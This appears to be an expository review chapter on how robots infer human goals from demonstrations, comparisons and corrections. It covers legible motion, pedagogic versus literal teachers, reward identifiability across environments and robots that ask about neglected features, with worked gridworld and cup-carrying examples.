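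Infants, too, seem to treat a demonstration differently when someone addresses it to them. Ho and colleagues reanalysed a 2013 study in which an adult switched on a light by touching it with their head. The goal could have been to turn the light on, or to turn it on with the head. Using the head looked deliberate if the adult's hands were free, but it was the only option if they were busy holding a blanket. Infants copied the head movement more often when the hands were free, but only if the adult had first caught their attention and called their name.

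### Legible and predictable reaches

A person working beside a robot has the opposite problem of inferring the robot's goal from its movements. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable reaching movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if an observer who already knows the target would expect it, which usually means a short, efficient movement, and legible if an observer who does not know the target can identify the target early.

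The two properties depend on opposite inferences. Predictability concerns P(ξ | g), the probability of the path given the goal, and legibility concerns P(g | ξ₀:ₜ), the probability of the goal given the path up to time t. The legibility score averages the second quantity over a movement that lasts until time T:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g | ξ₀:ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, for instance f(t) = T − t, so a path scores well if it reveals its target quickly. To compute the probabilities, the robot assumes that the observer expects efficient motion. If the observer initially considers the targets equally likely, they then favour whichever target the hand has come closer to.

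Two cups stand 20 cm apart in a row 40 cm in front of the robot's hand. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and each additional 10 cm of length divides a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The table compares paths made of two straight segments, according to how far right the hand is when it is halfway to the row.

| Position halfway | Observer's belief in the right-hand cup | Length of path |
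|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (direct path) | 61% | 41 cm |
| 10 cm | 70% | 42 cm |
| 15 cm | 76% | 46 cm |
| 30 cm | 84% | 64 cm |

A small swing outwards takes little extra effort and is informative, but widening it further takes increasing effort and adds less information. Real observers respond even less well to large swings than the calculation implies. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could depart from the expected one and tested the results on novices. Exaggeration made the target easier to recognise within the limit, but beyond it the movement confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. An observer who expects efficient motion may conclude from a very wide swing that the robot is going somewhere else.

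Experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa supported their prediction that the two properties can conflict. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several later experiments in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and others in which it drew more informative feedback from people. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied legible motion to a robot that guesses which object a person is steering it towards and then helps. When the robot moved legibly, people could see that it had guessed correctly and let it take over sooner. Their effort fell by 27%, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

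People exaggerate in a similar way with their own hands. *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures* cites studies in which movements meant to communicate took up more space and reached higher speeds than the same actions done for their own sake.

### When the learner expects too much of the teacher

If people act more clearly when teaching a task than when just doing it, a robot could try to use this by assuming that its teacher picks informative demonstrations. It could then learn from what the teacher avoided as well as from what the teacher did. Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this assumption is risky because a robot may not know whether a person is teaching or just doing the task.

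In one example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and must learn whether walking on grass is too. A literal person, who thinks only of the task, uses grass and pavement equally often if both are allowed. A pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that assumes a pedagogic person lowers it to zero. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

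Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds whenever the person and the robot want the same outcome. Write U(H, R) for how well they do together, with H₀ and H₁ for a literal and a pedagogic human, R₀ for a robot that assumes H₀, and R₁ for one that assumes H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a pedagogic human, and the last holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal human. The middle inequality holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. So a robot that wrongly assumes the human is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the human is pedagogic.

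The ball game illustrates the ranking. When both goals are equally common, a learner who expects a naive teacher infers the right goal every time from the clear teacher and 5/6 of the time from the naive one. A learner who expects the clear teacher also infers the right goal every time from the clear teacher, but only 3/4 of the time from the naive one. This learner takes (orange, pink) as proof of goal 2. It has to guess when it sees (orange, orange), because the clear teacher never draws that pair, whereas the learner who expects a naive teacher can identify the goal from it with certainty.

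The theorem does not settle which assumption a designer should choose, because the two mismatches it compares involve different teachers, and one of those teachers is better. For any given teacher, the robot with the correct assumption does at least as well. If a fraction p of teachers are pedagogic, assuming pedagogy pays on average only when

p·[U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p)·[U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)].

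The pedagogic assumption therefore works better when most teachers choose demonstrations the way the robot expects and a literal reading would miss much of what they convey. If many teachers ignore the learner, or if clear demonstrations are already easy to read literally, the literal assumption works better. In the ball game the left side is zero, so expecting a clear teacher never improves the learner's accuracy.

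Milli and Dragan applied both kinds of robot to the coloured-tile demonstrations, and the literal assumption did better with real people than the theorem guarantees. The literal robot identified the reward function at least as often as the pedagogic one, even from the Show group's paths, although the difference there was not statistically significant. When they replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as the theory predicts.

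Part of the explanation is that people demonstrate in different ways. The literal model described 89.7% of the Do group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better description for only 70.0% of the Show group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

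A model that predicts people better does not necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small data set of two goals and three possible demonstrations, only one of which is ambiguous. That demonstration occurs once for the first goal and twice for the second. The more accurate of two models gives every demonstration its actual frequency under each goal, and predicts the whole data set four times better than the other. Because the ambiguous demonstration makes up a third of the demonstrations for either goal, this model assigns both goals equal probability when it appears. The other model wrongly makes it twice as likely under the second goal. But the learner starts with equal probabilities for the goals, although the data contain twice as many demonstrations of the second, and the model's error happens to make up for that. The less accurate model therefore assigns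 a higher probability to the true goals. Goal inference depends on the ratio between a demonstration's probabilities under the rival goals.

Human learners may cope with the uncertainty better than these robots. In the experiment with 464 demonstrations, half of the observers of the Do group's paths read a false statement that the player was trying to teach them. Ho and colleagues found no sign that this statement helped less when it was false. They also simulated an observer that is unsure whether a demonstration is meant to teach and infers this along with the reward. It judged the Show group's paths more likely to be deliberate teaching and learned more from them. Such an observer still relies on a model of how people teach.

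### Several teachers with different styles

Teachers who differ from one another can also reduce ambiguity without meaning to. Suppose one person always balances a pole with a slight lean to the left. Their demonstrations fit both "keep the pole up" and "keep the pole leaning left". If a second person balances it with a lean to the right, the task seems to be keeping the pole up, with the lean just a habit.

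Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, built this idea into inverse reinforcement learning. They write the reward behind style i as

Rᵢ = R_task + αᵢ·Sᵢ,

where every style shares R_task, Sᵢ belongs to style i alone, and αᵢ is a weight set in advance. Neural networks represent all of these rewards. For each style, a policy tries to imitate the demonstrations, and the algorithm adjusts the rewards so that they score the real demonstrations above the imitations. A penalty on the size of Sᵢ pushes whatever the styles have in common into the shared reward.

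The method was tested on a simulated pole with 20 styles of balancing and a simulated one-legged robot that could either hop or crawl forwards. A program generated both sets of styles. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true task rewards across many trajectories, where 1 is perfect. The comparison method is a standard algorithm that learns a single reward.

| Task | Single reward | Separate task and style rewards |
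|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Moving forwards on one leg | 0.89 | 0.943 |

The single reward mixed the task with some of the styles, so it gave inaccurate scores to trajectories in other styles. The improvement was largest on the task with 20 styles, but two tasks are too few to show that the number of styles was the reason.

Ten people then taught a robot arm to return table tennis balls with a push, a slice or topspin, by moving the arm through each stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. Nobody knows the true reward for this task, so Chen and colleagues tested the learned reward by editing the recordings to make successful returns look like misses. The average learned task reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28, which suggests that it depends on whether the ball is returned.

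The method needs each demonstration to be labelled with its style. It also cannot distinguish a habit that all the teachers share from the task itself. If everybody leaned the pole to the left, the method would include leaning left in the task reward. Even with varied teachers, the data do not determine how to divide the reward between task and style, since the algorithm could move part of the task reward into every style's reward. The size penalty determines which division is chosen, much as Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards resolved the ambiguity in their method.

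### Training the teachers

Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach may be better than building robots that expect good teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried guiding novices who had only eight demonstrations to convey a movement. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen during training.

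In a larger study, *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first showed that a demonstration can succeed and still train a robot poorly. In simulation, they varied the path, grip angle or timing across demonstrations that all completed the task. Robots trained on the varied sets succeeded 70 percentage points less often, on average, than robots trained on consistent ones.

They then trained ten novices with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand, the right angle for the gripper and a speed limit. Ten others practised equally often without these cues. Afterwards everyone gave 30 new demonstrations per task with no cues. At handling blocks, robots that learned from the trained group had a success rate 63 percentage points higher than those that learned from the other group. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained group's advantage was 24 points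 on a task with an obstacle and 39 points on picking up unfamiliar fruit.

This advice seems to contradict the coloured-tile experiments, where variety made demonstrations more informative, but the learners differ. Sun and colleagues used a robot that copies the demonstrated actions without inferring a goal, so every irrelevant variation makes its task harder. The loops that showed an observer which tiles were safe would probably have taught this robot to walk in loops. A person who wants to be understood therefore has to know something about how the learner learns.

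The teacher also has to know what the learner is unsure about. In the coloured-tile experiment, everyone knew that the only open question was which of three colours were safe. People usually can't see what a robot is unsure about, so *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had a robot explain which part of a task it did not understand before people demonstrated it. The teacher and learner may also perceive the scene differently. *Show or Tell?* found in a teaching game between people that this mismatch harms verbal explanations more than demonstrations, but that demonstrations are less likely to convey nuance.

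## Two gridworlds: what demonstrations and comparisons can reveal at best

Even unlimited feedback from a perfect teacher can leave a learner unsure of the goal, because the environment limits what any behaviour in it can show. Larian and colleagues illustrate this with two small gridworlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell until it reaches one marked T. The cells are white or grey, and the reward is linear, with one weight for each colour. The two gridworlds have the same true weights and differ only in the arrangement of the colours and the position of T.

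For each board, they worked out which weights fit all the optimal demonstrations. The weights that fit the second board include all those that fit the first, plus some others. Teaching a robot on the first board therefore prepares it for both, while a robot taught only on the second may learn weights that send it the wrong way on the first. More demonstrations on the second board cannot prevent this, because the calculation already includes every optimal one.

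### Each piece of feedback rules out half the weights

If a teacher who makes no mistakes takes path ξ⁺ when ξ⁻ was available, the weights must satisfy the same constraint as after a perfectly reliable preference comparison:

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy it form a half-space. With two weights, this is one side of a line through the origin. Each further piece of feedback adds another line, and the weights on the permitted side of every line form a wedge with its tip at the origin.

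The three layouts below have no discounting, so Φ just counts cells. White cells have weight w₁ and grey cells have weight w₂.

| Layout | Path shown | Alternative | Constraint | If a white cell costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 white | 5 white | w₁ ≤ 0 | Grey could have any value |
| B | 5 white | 3 white, 1 grey | w₂ ≤ 2w₁ | Grey costs at least 2 |
| C | 3 white, 1 grey | 8 white | w₂ ≥ 5w₁ | Grey costs at most 5 |

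In layout A the paths differ by (3 − 5, 0) = (−2, 0), so −2w₁ ≥ 0. This shows only that the reward for a white cell is not positive. In layout B the difference is (5 − 3, 0 − 1) = (2, −1), so 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. The teacher crossed two extra white cells to avoid one grey cell, so if the reward for a white cell is −1, the reward for a grey cell is −2 or lower.

Each layout alone leaves half of the possible directions for the weights. A and B together leave 7.4%, and adding C reduces this to 4.2%. No number of layouts can determine the scale of the weights, but that ambiguity is harmless.

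Neither demonstrations nor comparisons can resolve the ambiguity about grey in layout A if walls keep the agent away from every grey cell. Any two paths then differ only in their number of white cells, so the grey weight cancels out of all the feedback. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. The differences Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′) between possible paths in one environment, together with every combination of them, form a set. If a second environment allows a difference outside this set, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback in the first environment but fail in the second.

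The proof starts from the true weights and changes them in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment. In the example, this means changing only the grey weight. If the true weights are −1 and −3, changing the grey weight from −3 to −1.5 makes no difference in layout A, but in layout B the robot would now cross the grey cell.

Ambiguity can also remain when the theorem's condition does not hold. An environment that offered the choices from both A and B would involve both colours, but grey penalties of 3 and 10 would both fit. A robot that settled on 10 would take the wrong path in layout C.

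To check whether their two boards were a special case, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of two rows by three cells. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

### Few demonstrations or many comparisons

On their first board, Larian and colleagues also compared four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to a path the robot has taken, and emergency stops. A correction means that the new path is better than the old one from the same starting point, and a stop means that standing still is better than carrying on. For each kind, they drew random sets of 1 to 20 pieces of feedback and measured the share of possible weights that still fitted them.

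With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward weights the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration yields many constraints, while a comparison yields only one, because in every cell along the path the teacher passed over actions that would have been worse.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons reveal the most about the reward, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. An ideal teacher demonstrates only the best path, so the learner doesn't find out how the other paths rank against each other. Suppose three paths lead to T: one crosses 3 white cells, another 8 white cells, and the last 4 white cells and 1 grey. If each white cell has reward w₁ = −1 and each grey cell has reward w₂ = −3, the totals are −3, −8 and −7, and the teacher always takes the first path. This shows the learner that w₁ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which sets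 no upper limit on the penalty for grey. A person who compares the other two paths prefers the one with a total of −7, which shows that w₂ ≥ 4w₁, so the penalty for grey is at most four times the penalty for white.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are always at least as informative as unlimited demonstrations, because every constraint from a demonstration is also a comparison between the best path and another one. Comparisons are strictly better only if the demonstrations leave some ranking open, which the researchers assume.

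The advantage of comparisons takes a lot of feedback to appear. Comparisons came close to demonstrations from about 15 pieces of feedback onward, but demonstrations were still slightly ahead at 20, even on a board with only two weights to learn. This test used random pairs, but a learner can also choose which pairs to ask about.

### Rewards that the same data cannot separate

The wedges depend on a linear reward and a teacher who makes no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues drop the first assumption and vary the second. They treat a source of data as a function f that maps the true reward function to the data a learner would have after unlimited observation. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the invariance partition of f is the division of all reward functions into these groups. With enough data, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward, but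 can't tell which member of the group it is.

Another function, g, describes what the learner does with the reward. For instance, g(R) could be the set of optimal policies for R. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In their analysis a reward can depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. One way to change such a reward without changing the behaviour is potential shaping:

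R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where the potential h assigns a number to each state, and zero to any state that ends the task. The bonus in Zha and colleagues' method has this form, with γ = 1. Here the added terms sum to −h(s₀) over a whole trajectory, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For example, without discounting, a designer could add a point for every step towards T and subtract one for every step away from it.

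Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward constant. Suppose that stepping forward on a slippery floor ends the task on a dry cell 80% of the time and on a wet cell 20% of the time. Rewards of 1 for dry and 0 for wet average 0.8, and so do rewards of 0.5 for dry and 2 for wet, although the second pair makes the wet cell the better outcome.

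The table lists what remains undetermined after unlimited data from one environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
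| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least as much as with noisy comparisons, and also the scale of the reward |

Noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a person who chooses one path 73% of the time values it about 1 point more than the other, and a person who chooses it 88% of the time values it about 2 points more. Someone who never made mistakes would choose the better path every time in both cases. The learner can infer the size of the difference from noisy choices only if the mistakes follow this exact formula and it sees each choice often enough to measure its frequency.

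If the robot will act optimally in the same environment, almost all of this ambiguity is harmless. The exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of the outcomes. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 give three outcomes the same order as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. But an action that leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability is worth 5 on average. That is less than the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and more under the second.

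Skalse and colleagues add that practical learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy. It may then also matter whether the learned reward ranks the imperfect policies correctly.

### When the floor becomes more slippery

Redistribution becomes harmful when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor can also take a detour worth 0.7 for certain. Stepping forward is worth 0.8 under both rewards, so a demonstration shows the same choice either way. If the chance of landing on the wet cell rises to 50%, stepping forward is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 1.25 under the second. A robot optimising the first reward then takes the detour, while one optimising the second still steps forward.

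Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment without affecting the data from the old one. This applies to both optimal and noisily rational demonstrations. Comparisons of complete trajectories do better here because a person can compare an attempt that ended on the wet cell with one that ended on the dry cell. But comparisons cannot determine the reward for a step that was impossible in training and becomes possible later.

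Transfer fails in Larian and colleagues' gridworlds because the feedback is consistent with a whole wedge of reward weights. Redistribution can't be the cause, since it requires a reward that depends on the next state, and the reward in these gridworlds depends only on the current cell.

Potential shaping remains harmless in the new environment if the learner stores it in the form above and the discount factor stays the same. But a learner that stores only R(s, a) must replace h(s′) with its average over the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the added terms no longer cancel.

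### Behaviour in two environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a second environment helps identify rewards of the form R(s, a). They assume that the demonstrator maximises the reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying their actions, which produces a version of noisily rational behaviour. They also assume that the learner knows λ, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the exact probability of each action.

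Even so, one environment leaves a free number for every state. For any function v(s) that a learner might pick, exactly one reward explains the policy π and makes v(s) the demonstrator's expected future reward from state s:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. On a board with 6 cells and 4 actions there are 24 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 18 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so 6 remain free. In everyday terms, somebody who steps onto a grey cell may like grey cells or may like where the step leads, and their choices in one environment cannot separate the two.

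If the same person also acts in a second environment, the formula must give the same reward for both. This gives 24 equations, and the 12 unknowns are the values of the cells in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which never affects behaviour. A second discount factor can replace the second environment, because a more impatient person gives less weight to where a step leads.

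Cao and colleagues' definition of "enough" is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test. The test uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ for the two environments side by side for each action a, then stacking the results for all actions. With n states, two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (its number of independent rows) is 2n − 1, which is 11 for the board with 6 cells. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so the test needs care with real data.

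The test always fails if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can then determine the reward. A person may enjoy sunshine, but their choices cannot reveal this because they get the same amount whatever they choose. This ambiguity does no harm until an agent gains some influence over the weather.

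Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes it easier to identify, as long as the true reward has that form. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which two demonstrators are enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

Economists often avoid the need for a second environment by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang describes a model of bus maintenance in which the modeller fixes the cost of replacing the engine. The demonstrator's behaviour then determines all the other rewards. If the fixed cost is wrong, the model still reproduces the observed behaviour, but it can mispredict what happens when the transition probabilities change.

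Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning aims to learn from one environment which part of the behaviour is due to the reward and which to a potential. Kang shows that it succeeds only under restrictive conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, the outcome of every action must be certain, the possible moves must connect the states in a suitable way, and training must reach its exact optimum.

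### Learning from a series of tasks

A robot that does many tasks for one person can use each task to learn what the person wants in general. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that has to park. The reward for parking is easy to write down, but a car that earns it might still box in neighbouring cars. They therefore split the reward into a known part R for the current task and a hidden part θ, such as courtesy to other drivers, that is the same in every task.

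If the robot may design the tasks, it can find θ by a method that resembles bargaining. In each state, the person can either stay for good or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The robot sets the task reward R(s) and observes whether the person stays. If they stay, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero.

Suppose that being on a grey cell is worth −0.3 to the person, and the robot knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1. The person leaves when there is no payment, so the value is at most 0. They stay when the payment is 0.5, so the value is at least −0.5. They leave when it is 0.25, so the value lies between −0.5 and −0.25. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state at once, so seven are enough to estimate every value to within 0.01, however many states there are. However, each demonstration must show what the person would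 do from every state, which is far more than a single trajectory.

A robot usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them and count the robot's mistakes. In each task the robot proposes a policy. The proposal counts as a mistake if it falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance ε, and only then does the person demonstrate a better one. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the reward weights still possible, and it chooses its policy using the weights at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot fits a smaller ellipsoid around the other half.

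With d features, the number of mistakes never exceeds

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε),

however many tasks the adversary sets. For two features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, the limit is 48. The robot may never learn θ. If the adversary repeats the same task for ever, the robot can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, with most of the ambiguity still there.

These guarantees require a person who always acts optimally and can tell when the robot's policy falls short by more than ε. The robot must know how each environment works, and θ must stay the same from task to task. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, each trajectory has to start from the state where the robot went wrong, and the limit on the number of mistakes is much higher.

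### Choosing the environments

Larian and colleagues let the teacher choose the environments. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first lists every constraint on the weights that any of the four kinds of feedback could produce in any training environment. It picks the environment that offers the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within these environments in the same way.

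Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 environments, one of six-by-six boards and the other of mazes with lava. The maze layouts varied, but the true reward always had the same four weights: −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. They kept ten environments in each set from the teacher and used them to measure regret, the amount by which the learned policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. They repeated everything ten times and compared HSCOT with a teacher that gave the same amount of feedback at random.

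On the boards, learners taught by HSCOT had zero regret in the unseen environments with every kind of feedback, and in the mazes they had almost none. Learners taught by the random teacher did worse in every case. HSCOT covered all the constraints, while the random teacher covered only a small fraction of them.

| Average number of environments used | Boards, HSCOT | Boards, random | Mazes, HSCOT | Mazes, random |
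|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The random teacher used more environments than HSCOT but taught less, so variety alone does not explain HSCOT's success. Choosing environments and feedback that show the learner new differences matters more. In the mazes, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, which has the largest weight, whereas two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

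HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the true weights exactly and so could simply write them down. The results therefore show how much well-chosen feedback can convey, but do not provide a method that an ordinary user could follow. The unseen environments also came from the same generator as the training environments. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous movement for later work.

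### A wrong model of the person

All these theorems assume that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses. Skalse and colleagues point out that real demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisily rational in exactly the assumed way.

Suppose that each white cell carries a penalty of 1 and each grey cell a penalty of 1.5. In layout B, the best path crosses the grey cell and has a total penalty of 4.5, compared with 5 for the white path, but the teacher misjudges the distance and takes the white path. A learner that assumes an error-free teacher concludes that the grey penalty is at least 2, which permanently rules out the true value of 1.5. A learner that uses a noisily rational model with β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 38%. But if the teacher takes the white path every time out of habit, each repetition moves this second learner's estimate further from the true value.

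More data makes a learner more certain but does not correct such an error. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that, in a model with a linear reward and noisily rational behaviour, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best under the wrong model. Their measure of error also excludes changes to the weights that leave behaviour unchanged, such as changes to the grey weight in layout A.

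Behaviour in several environments can sometimes reveal that a model is wrong. Suppose the teacher who avoided the grey cell in layout B later crosses three grey cells to avoid five white ones. The first choice implies that the penalty for a grey cell is at least twice that for a white cell, but the second implies that it is at most 1.67 times as large. If the learner also knows from layout A that white cells are not rewarding, the only weights that fit all three choices are zero. Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows for the possibility that no single reward fits the behaviour in two environments. But a teacher who overestimates the grey penalty by the same amount everywhere would produce no contradiction.

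## Carrying a cup past a laptop: instructions and further demonstrations

People who guide a robot arm by hand are less consistent than the teacher who always took the white path out of habit, because they have to watch several things at once. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied this with an arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. A laptop sits on the table, and a person stands beside it.

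Suppose the shortest path would pass 10 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person, but the teacher moves the robot's arm along a path 30 cm from each. This path fits "avoid the laptop", "stay near the person" and both together. If the person later sits down at the laptop, the robot should keep its distance under the first goal but come close under the second. The robot could ask for further demonstrations, or the teacher could give a short instruction with each demonstration.

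### Indifference or inattention

Suppose that over ten demonstrations the cup passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 60 cm. The teacher may not care about the distance, or may care about it but have been busy keeping the cup level. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu express both possibilities in one formula:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + β_d w_d Φ_d(ξ)).

This is the noisily rational model with a separate β for each feature. The weight wᵢ is how much the teacher cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it while demonstrating.

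The two numbers appear only as a product, so demonstrations cannot separate them. A weight of 2 with half the attention gives the same probabilities as a weight of 1 with full attention. If the teacher pays no attention to the laptop, every laptop weight gives the same probabilities, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. A feature is underspecified if it matters to the teacher but the demonstrations contain little information about it. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one β for all features, so they wrongly infer a low weight when the teacher is inattentive. A robot that learned from these demonstrations might carry the cup over the keyboard.

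The teacher could resolve the ambiguity with another demonstration on the same table, and only needs to know that the robot is unsure. In the gridworld, no demonstration could have shown the reward for grey cells, because walls kept the agent away from all of them.

### Measuring how much each feature varies

A feature that the teacher controls carefully should have similar values in every demonstration, while a neglected one should vary more. The robot therefore computes the variance of each feature over the n demonstrations:

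σᵢ² = Σⱼ (Φᵢ(ξⱼ) − mᵢ)² / (n − 1),

where mᵢ is the feature's average value.

A feature's variance is hard to interpret on its own, because features have different scales and some vary even in careful demonstrations. For comparison, Merker, Walker and Bobu simulated demonstrations from teachers who attended to each possible combination of features. They repeatedly drew ten of these demonstrations and recorded each feature's variance, which gave two reference distributions per feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who ignored it.

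The robot then compares every set U of features that the teacher might have neglected. Bayes' rule gives

P(U | σ₁², …, σ_d²) ∝ P(U) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_d,

where pᵢ is the probability of the observed variance of feature i. It comes from the "ignored" distribution if i is in U and from the "attended" distribution if it is not.

Suppose there are only two features, the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. The distance varied a lot, and its variance has probability 0.30 if the teacher ignored it and 0.02 if the teacher attended to it. The tilt varied little, and its variance has probability 0.05 if the teacher ignored it and 0.40 if the teacher attended to it. The four possible sets of features the teacher attended to are equally likely at first.

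| Neglected features | Probability of both variances | Probability of this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 | 6% |
| Laptop distance | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 83% |
| Tilt | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 1% |
| Both | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 10% |

The robot picks the most probable set, so it would ask about the laptop.

The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also cause false alarms because they vary widely when nobody is controlling them. Before the test, the robot therefore uses a language model to predict which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drops the rest.

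A feature can have low variance even if the teacher paid no attention to it. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, every path may pass it at about the same distance. The two reference distributions then overlap, and the test cannot be used to determine whether the teacher was avoiding the laptop. The formula also treats the variances as independent, although features are often linked. In a narrow gap between the laptop and the person, a teacher who carefully controls the cup's distance from one also steadies its distance from the other.

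### Asking about the laptop

The robot then tells the teacher which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature, whereas the people who walked over coloured tiles chose informative paths without such a prompt.

The robot learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but assumes that the teacher paid attention to different features in each. If it asked about the laptop, it gives the laptop a low β in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the opposite for the other features. The learned weight for the laptop then depends mainly on the new demonstrations, while the weights for tilt and height still depend on the old ones. Without this adjustment, a teacher who let the cup drift upwards while concentrating on the laptop would seem not to care about height.

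Merker, Walker and Bobu first tested the method in simulation. The reward had four features: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on whatever the robot asked about. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest.

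These questions worked better than questions about random features, and nearly as well as always asking about the right one, whichever single feature the teacher had ignored. They also helped with every pair of ignored features, by varying amounts. When the teacher had ignored the height above the table, the robot scored well from the start, because paths that were good in the other three respects also tended to stay low. An underspecified feature therefore does not always lead to bad behaviour. The method still worked when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

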